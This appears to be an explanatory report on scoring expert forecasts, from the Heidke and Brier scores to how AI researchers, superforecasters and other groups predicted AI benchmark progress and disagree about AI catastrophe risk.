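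In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle worked out a score that meteorologists now call the Heidke skill score. It starts from the number of forecasts Finley would have got right by luck if he had scattered his 100 warnings at random. On average he would have hit about 1.8 tornadoes and given 2,653.8 correct all-clears, for a total of 2,655.6. The score is the share of the distance from there to perfection that he covered:

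(2,708 − 2,655.6) ÷ (2,803 − 2,655.6) ≈ 0.36

Random guessing scores 0 on average, always saying "no tornado" scores 0, and perfect forecasting scores 1. Finley scored about a third, which seems a fair measure of his real but limited skill.

Doolittle doubted that his score had any scientific value, because it still mixed warnings with all-clears. Finley scores 0.22 and 0.52 on two other measures from 1884, which treat correct all-clears differently. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to drop the single score and compare how often tornadoes followed warnings (28%) and all-clears (0.9%). An official can do the same with an adviser by comparing how often trouble followed the adviser's warnings and reassurances.

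### Calibration and resolution

Many experts give probabilities instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of how accurate these forecasts are is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, showed that the Brier score has three parts:

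Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains how to calculate calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. The method groups forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and how often it happened overall (the base rate), averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends on the cases and not on the forecaster.

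Suppose four forecasters each assess the same ten cases, two of which turn out to be dangerous. Two forecasters give every case the same probability. The other two pick out the same five cases as suspicious, including the two dangerous ones, and disagree only about how worried to be.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
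| Says 0% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Says 40% for the suspicious cases, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Says 80% for the suspicious cases, 0% for the rest | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the cases are dangerous. But this forecast, like the rock's, is the same for every case, so it doesn't help an official decide which ones to worry about.

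The forecaster who always says 0% and the one who says 80% have the same Brier score, and both do worse than someone who repeats the base rate. An official who knows that the second forecaster exaggerates twofold can halve the 80% and get the best forecasts in the table, but can't do anything similar with a constant 0%. Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide to checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can repair calibration but can't improve resolution. An expert who reliably exaggerates or plays down risks can therefore be more useful than a well-calibrated one who gives every case the same number.

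Correcting an expert in this way takes a long record, and ten cases would be far too few. A short record can also make resolution look better than it is. If someone makes ten forecasts and uses a different percentage each time, every group contains a single case, so the event's frequency in each group is either 0% or 100%. The formula then gives the highest possible resolution, even if the person chose the percentages at random.

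### Better than what?

Forecasters usually report skill as an improvement on a baseline, a simple rule anyone could have followed. In the table, saying 20% every time scores 0.16 and the best forecaster scores 0.12, so the best forecaster's skill is 25%.

The result depends heavily on which rule is used for comparison. Siegert thinks the long-run average is often a poor choice, and shows why with forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of clear warming. On a measure similar to the Brier score, a computer model's errors were about 36% smaller than those from always forecasting the average for the whole period, but only about 23% smaller than those from forecasts based on the previous summer's temperature. The model was equally accurate in both comparisons, but the second rule picked up some of the warming.

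The capabilities of AI systems have also followed a steep trend. Anyone who said in 2022 that the systems would keep improving has easily beaten a baseline of "no change", but so has anyone who drew a straight line through the latest test scores. To do better than that line, an expert had to foresee where progress would depart from it. Experts who reassured people by predicting that progress was about to stall were forecasting such a departure, so the trend is the right baseline for them too.

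### Disasters too rare to score

These scores are of little use for the rare dangers that worry officials most. If the volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, someone who always predicts "no" has about a 90% chance of being right every year for a century. If the true risk is ten times higher, that chance is still 37%. A hundred years without an eruption therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 2.5, and ten years favour it by a factor of only about 1.1.

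The Brier score also barely distinguishes an expert who says 0% every year from one who correctly says 0.1%. In the long run, the first expert's average score is one millionth worse. The difference between their forecasts would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to pay for defences.

A track record also reflects only the one course that history took. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to forecast events in world politics up to 25 years ahead, including which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers and then rescored them as if history had gone differently. The same forecasts would have given the specialists a larger advantage over the generalists if Iran had acquired the bomb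 before 2022, and no advantage if there had been a nuclear war.

Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid rare disasters because they need questions that can be settled quickly. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in such contests, first became known through a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the tournament's questions concerned events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Such questions are a good way to find people who can tell 30% from 60%, but they provide no direct evidence that those people can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

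An official can check whether an adviser's small probabilities fit together without waiting for a disaster. If the yearly risk is *f* and each year is independent of the others, the risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, for example, amounts to 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts, which are adding up the yearly risks to get 100% and reusing the yearly figure of 1%. An adviser who gives about the same answer for one year and for twenty-five has probably not thought about either, unless they can explain why the danger should soon pass. Consistent answers can still be wrong if the yearly figure is wrong.

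### When does skill carry over?

Since disasters are too rare to score, officials usually have to judge an expert on more common events and hope that the skill carries over. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) examines when experts' intuition is reliable. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in human judgment, wrote it with Gary Klein, who had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Experts develop reliable intuition if their subject contains regular signs of what is coming, and if they have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions, and some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain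 how.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them and the hunches came true. Conversely, a sound warning of disaster can be recorded as a false alarm if officials act on it and prevent the disaster.

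Even within a profession, experts can be much better at some tasks than others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term judgments comes late and is hard to interpret. Experts' confidence carries over to other tasks more easily than their skill does, because nothing in their own experience shows them where their skill ends.

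Kahneman and Klein considered long-term political forecasting close to hopeless, largely because of Tetlock's earlier book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock had collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. The study found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation when forecasting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the experts did no better than monkeys throwing darts, and this version of the result spread widely, but Tetlock and colleagues say the study never showed this.

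Some of Tetlock's experts did better than others. According to Collins's summary of the book in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the "foxes", who drew on many ideas and remembered their mistakes, were better calibrated and better at telling cases apart than the "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Tetlock writes in his opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, that the qualities the media look for in a commentator tend to go with poor judgment, which is relevant to an official who knows an expert mainly from television.

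The long-range study suggests that "hopeless" was too strong. Specialists forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons better than generalists did, and their lead grew over longer periods. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up from Tetlock's group, measures roughly how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that acquired the weapons than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. At 25 years the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. On changes to national borders, however, the specialists had no advantage. The samples were small, and some of the questions were easy. In 1988, for example, it took no special insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons.

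### Forecasting AI and forecasting politics

Several people who warn about AI have impressive records, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, doubts that those records will remain as good a guide as they have been. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to turn into chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they worked, and then to act as agents. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, each with its own technology, but neither happened as he described. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, had China centralising its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

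According to Nardo, people like Kokotajlo did well because they took steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. But no trend line shows how the public will react to a serious AI accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Skill at extrapolating capabilities will matter less as politics, the economy and culture have more influence on how AI turns out.

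This fits the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set out. Capabilities have improved fairly regularly, and new models give forecasters feedback every few months, while political turning points are rare and seldom repeat. But most of Nardo's evidence comes from one forecaster, and the division between technical and political forecasts is less clear than Nardo suggests. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) credits Kokotajlo with foreseeing the American restrictions on selling chips to China, although Kokotajlo expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He was also right that AI companies would soon earn enough to cover the cost of training runs above $100 million. One of his clearer mistakes was to expect new chip factories too soon, and building them depends at least as much on engineering as on politics.

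Officials can still sensibly use Nardo's argument to separate an expert's claims by subject. If an expert has predicted AI capabilities well, that is a reason to listen to their forecasts of what AI will be able to do and when. It is a much weaker reason to accept their view that governments will fail to respond, or that they will manage perfectly well. A superforecaster's excellent record on elections and wars supports their views on government responses more than their views on AI capabilities. Researchers have begun to score forecasts about AI itself, which may narrow that gap.

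### What to ask about a record

Officials should first find out who chose the questions. Finley had to forecast for every district on a fixed schedule, so he couldn't stay silent on difficult days. Commentators can, and they can also fill their records with easy predictions. Researchers' choice of questions can also make experts look worse or better. The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock's questions were unfairly hard on the experts, while the questions about nuclear weapons may have made them look better than they were. A record is most useful if the expert had to answer every question on a list that somebody else drew up, and if those questions resemble the one the official now faces.

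Policymakers can also compare an expert's track record with how a simple rule would have done on the same predictions. For a rare event, the rule might be to say "no" every time, and for a technology that keeps improving, it might be to say "the trend continues". Without this comparison, policymakers can't tell whether a hit rate of 95% is excellent or worthless.

A track record can also undercount misses. Finley published his misses, but he had reports from only about 800 stations, too few to cover the territory. If he gave an all-clear and nobody reported the tornado that followed, the forecast counted as a success. Vague forecasts hide misses more thoroughly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to score and that others depended on information that is hard to find or no longer exists. Kokotajlo told Collier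 that his own predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to judge properly. He conceded that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but thought there might be as much of it as he had predicted without anyone having noticed.

Experts can make this kind of excuse in good faith. After the American invasion of Iraq, some supporters who had expected to find weapons of mass destruction said the weapons would still turn up, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make. The remedy is to agree on what would count as a miss before the outcome is known.

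Some wrong predictions come from people the official has never heard of. If 1,000 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about 31 will get all five right, and a few may become famous for it. When an expert's reputation rests on one well-known prediction, whether of disaster or calm, an official should ask what else that expert predicted and how many other people were guessing at the time.

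## How well have different groups predicted AI progress?

AI researchers and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate how fast AI systems' test scores would rise, and superforecasters have usually been further off. People who expected fast progress have predicted test scores better, but some expected its effects on jobs or public opinion too soon. The evidence comes from tournaments and surveys in which people gave dates or probabilities in advance.

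### A tournament on threats to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons. The institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in one post, but some sources reverse these figures.

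*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available on biological catastrophes, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams debated the questions and revised their answers again. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that helped other people forecast better. Participants made their last changes by October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

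By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
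| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad result alone doesn't prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but the four results together are stronger evidence that the forecasts were too low. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four happening could be no higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts were closer every time,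 but they also underestimated how fast AI would progress.

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

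The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. If they had simply assumed that new technology disappoints, the results would look roughly like this. Six results are too few to establish that they did, and some of them surely looked at the particulars. Still, when a superforecaster calls an AI development unlikely, an official could usefully ask whether the forecaster would say the same of any new technology.

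Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual participants were no more accurate than two rules that need no expertise, predicting that nothing will change and predicting that the trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

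The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

### Do better forecasters worry more about AI?

The participants disagreed widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The institute checked whether those who made more accurate short-run forecasts were more or less worried about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers.

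This weakens any claim that the best forecasters are on one side. It doesn't show that forecasting skill has no bearing on judgments of long-run risk, because a score from 38 questions depends a lot on luck. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry about AI were 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1, but lasting skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores. The institute would then expect to measure a correlation of only 0.15, which is about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero.

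The scores also combine different subjects, so someone who understood AI unusually well but knew little about hydrogen would have earned only modest credit for it. Skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to the political questions behind much of the disagreement about catastrophe. If worried and calm forecasters are equally accurate in the short run, this tournament gives an official no reason to prefer either group's risk estimates, which differ greatly.

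More of these forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters a 1% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI roughly means AI that can match people across most mental work.

### Was 2022 an unlucky year?

Earlier, from 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI would score on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and that the actual score on one benchmark, MATH, fell in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible. The superforecasters, who took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, missed by the most. By the second year machine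 learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The best calibrated forecasts were Steinhardt's own and those from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

Metaculus users had been less successful in a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, where their forecasts as a whole only narrowly beat chance. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 questions with clear answers and found that the forecasts did not lean towards fast or slow progress overall. Users had underestimated scores on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of those questions had little to do with AI progress, such as a group about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

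Even before ChatGPT, forecasters consistently underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. But the same people could overestimate other numbers connected with AI.

### A panel of prominent experts

In June 2025 the institute began a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they sought out the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts took the task fairly seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

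Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The table combines these comparisons with results the institute published itself.

| Subject | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Experts 75% and the public 50% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
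| Score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3 by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
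| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 within weeks. But the test was small. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025.

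The third row covers METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, after being told that the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a result more than twice that long for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With over seven months left in the year, this result passed the public's year-end forecast and came close to the other two forecasts.

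The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Even if the solution holds, it counts only slightly against a 10% forecast. The median also doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. A quarter of them had put the chance of a solution by 2040 above 81% and another quarter had put it below 30%, so an official who asked only one expert could have heard either answer.

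In June 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. If faulty problems had been holding scores down, part of the rise since then came from correcting them. But the score had already reached 40% before the revision, above the 32% that Todd, a panel member more bullish than most, had predicted for the end of 2026.

The panel predicted some of AI's wider effects more accurately. Most forecasters expected people to be using AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd writes that most also expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and that none had appeared by October. A forecaster's reassurance about AI's economic effects can therefore prove correct even if their forecast of its capabilities was wrong.

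### The dates that AI researchers gave

The longest record of researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts. Since 2016, its leader, Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. In the first survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) suggests their answers might be worth having because, although individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been surprisingly regular over long periods, and researchers could use similar trends in AI to make their forecasts.

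At first the researchers' forecasts seemed accurate. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the survey in 2023 and found it about right. Six milestones had arrived later than the median forecast or not at all, and six had arrived earlier. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it became able to that year. The only result outside the range they had been 90% sure of was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

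AI Impacts then repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later. Some had already been reached before the survey, including an AI beating top poker players in 2019, which the researchers expected in 2027. Asking about milestones that had already been reached may have confused people, but Alexander considers ChatGPT a fairer test. It appeared three months after the survey and reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

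Alexander suspects that many of the researchers were choosing a length of time that sounded reasonable. He cites Platt's law, which says that people tend to place transformative AI about thirty years away whenever you ask them. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone date moved three years later, halfway between not changing and moving the full six years. A habit of saying "five to ten years" for moderately hard tasks would have produced excellent predictions in 2016, when those tasks were about that far away, and poor ones in 2022, when they were months away.

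The 2022 answers are nearly a real example of a likelihood ratio of 1. The researchers gave about the same dates for tasks that AI was about to master as for tasks that remained out of reach, and the order in which they expected milestones to be reached correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. An official who heard "about five years" that summer learned very little about whether a capability was close.

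The good grade for 2016 also depends on when Alexander gave it. A fifty-year forecast can be shown to be too late at any time, but it can't be shown to be too early until the fifty years are over. In 2023, none of the most distant dates had been shown to be wrong. One was 2066, for proving new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. AI had done this by 2026, about forty years ahead of the forecast, so a review today would find that the 2016 researchers' forecast for mathematics was also too late.

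In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, who predicted that machines would outperform people at every task 13 years earlier than researchers had predicted in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cautions that the respondents are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting, though their familiarity with the technology makes them "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses."

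A later survey produced one of the largest misses on record. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years later. Todd had forecast a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, which Todd calls "woefully off".

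### Were the optimists about AI too fast?

People who expect rapid progress have been wrong too. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, hospitals still need radiologists, and medical students who took his advice would have turned away from the profession. Hinton based a conclusion about the whole job on a forecast about reading images, but radiologists also talk to doctors, choose scans and take responsibility for mistakes.

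In a larger test, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes most of them as fairly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. If enthusiasm or fear inflates forecasts, we would expect this group's forecasts to be inflated.

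| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's new o3 model | 40% | 40.7% |
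| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' predictions of AI test scores were about right on the whole. Their predictions were too high for SWE-bench Verified and clearly too low for Cybench, where some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. The forecasters expected about half the revenue AI companies earned. An outdated starting figure explains part of this error, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. They also expected public concern to rise much more than it did.

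Forecasters also underestimated biological and chemical risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from medium to high, which it did. A 30% forecast can easily come true, so the forecasters' written reasons are more revealing than the number. Many had argued that AI wouldn't give meaningful help to people without expert training, but Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 did give such help. The question also depended on OpenAI's rating system, which OpenAI could change. It dropped its persuasion category partway through the year, so nobody could score the forecasts about persuasion.

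Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their short-run forecasts than those who expected it later. In the XPT, too, short-run accuracy was not associated with either side of the long-run argument.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, made bolder predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own predictions and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, so a year of predicted progress took about eighteen and a half months. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, as more data came in.

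The scenario predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted OpenAI's $500 billion valuation about four months too early. It slightly underestimated revenue at the end of 2025, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The gap was much wider by September 2026, when the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year and Anthropic, by Todd's estimate, was earning about $65 billion.

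Lifland and Kokotajlo had an interest in a good grade, and the grade depends on choices they made. Averaging across individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% even in February. On time horizons, the pace was 104% of what one version of their model implied and 66% of their published curve, which contained an error. They disclosed these choices and preferred the less flattering average. The scenario also described the course of events they considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

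The scenario was off by months on these measures. Its most dramatic part, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to far surpassing people, was set in 2027 and is still untested. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the original pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or a little later if growth in computing power slows.

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd writes that someone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to eighteen would have "done pretty well". This evidence is useful but rougher than the panel results, because company leaders mostly make loose public remarks, and a reader has to decide which ones to count and when they came true. The dates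 for their boldest predictions have also not passed yet. Murphy and colleagues describe the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

### One mistake or many?

If dozens of forecasters each made a separate mistake, their errors would tend to cancel out in the average. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. When any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*, and all the forecasters are equally accurate, the typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is the typical error of one forecaster multiplied by:

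√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If 100 forecasters make unrelated errors, the typical error of their average forecast is a tenth of one forecaster's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it is still 71% of one forecaster's, and adding a million more forecasters would barely reduce it.

Different groups seem to have made largely the same errors in predicting AI capabilities. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters both underestimated all four AI results, even though they had different backgrounds and began in separate teams. On LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. On time horizons, even the public gave nearly the same answer as the experts. Agreement across professions may add little evidence, because the groups may all have been looking at the same few charts.

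Todd's explanation for the errors is plausible. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. That single misjudgment would produce low forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons. Todd also admits to misreading test scores, which tend to climb slowly at first and then quickly. Going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

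Extending the trend would have worked better than expecting it to slow, but the forecast depends on the starting score and the type of curve, and a careful expert could still have been far too low. On FrontierMath, the score was 2% at the end of 2024, or 24% counting o3, and 40.7% a year later. A straight line through these figures gives 70% for September 2026 if it starts from 2%, and 53% if it starts from 24%. A curve on which the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor each month gives 91% and 55% respectively. The actual score was 94%, above all four forecasts, although the June corrections may account for some of the difference.

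Not every group made this error. The AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Months after they made that forecast, the typical LEAP expert didn't expect 75% until 2030. The AI Digest's respondents had chosen to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on social media or in a newsletter, and many probably already believed that progress would be fast. That belief helped their accuracy in 2025 but would have hurt it if progress had stalled, so one good year is limited evidence that they had better judgment than the LEAP experts.

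Because the errors were shared, officials should count the many missed forecasts as a few large surprises rather than dozens of separate failures. There has been more than one surprise, since the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest were already too low three years before the speed-up that Todd describes. If an expert confidently says that AI will not soon manage some task with checkable answers, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of code, officials can reasonably treat this as weak reassurance unless the expert can explain what will slow progress down.

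Moving every AI forecast earlier by the same amount would be a mistake. The record supports earlier dates for test scores and company revenue, but not for public concern or the disappearance of radiologists. Forecasters also learn from their errors. Todd reports having stopped making mistakes about the trend by the end of 2025, so an official who corrected Todd's forecasts from then on would overshoot. The LEAP panel's answers on time horizons in spring 2026 suggest that many experts had not yet fully corrected their forecasts.

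## Why do experts and superforecasters disagree about AI catastrophe?

AI experts think an AI catastrophe this century is much more likely than superforecasters do, and months of paid debate have hardly changed either group's mind. Both groups expect AI to outdo people at most mental work by 2100, but they disagree about how quickly such AI would take control from people and how far to trust a chain of reasoning about something that has never happened. Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement, since each group can describe the other's arguments.

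### Four months of argument

In the XPT, the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every extinction threat, but the difference was much larger for AI. The groups disagreed less about near-term progress. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

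*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, despite the rewards for persuasive arguments.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that two perfectly rational people must reach the same probability if they start with the same beliefs and their final probabilities are common knowledge between them. Experts and superforecasters who still disagree must therefore have started from different beliefs, reasoned imperfectly or doubted each other's judgment.

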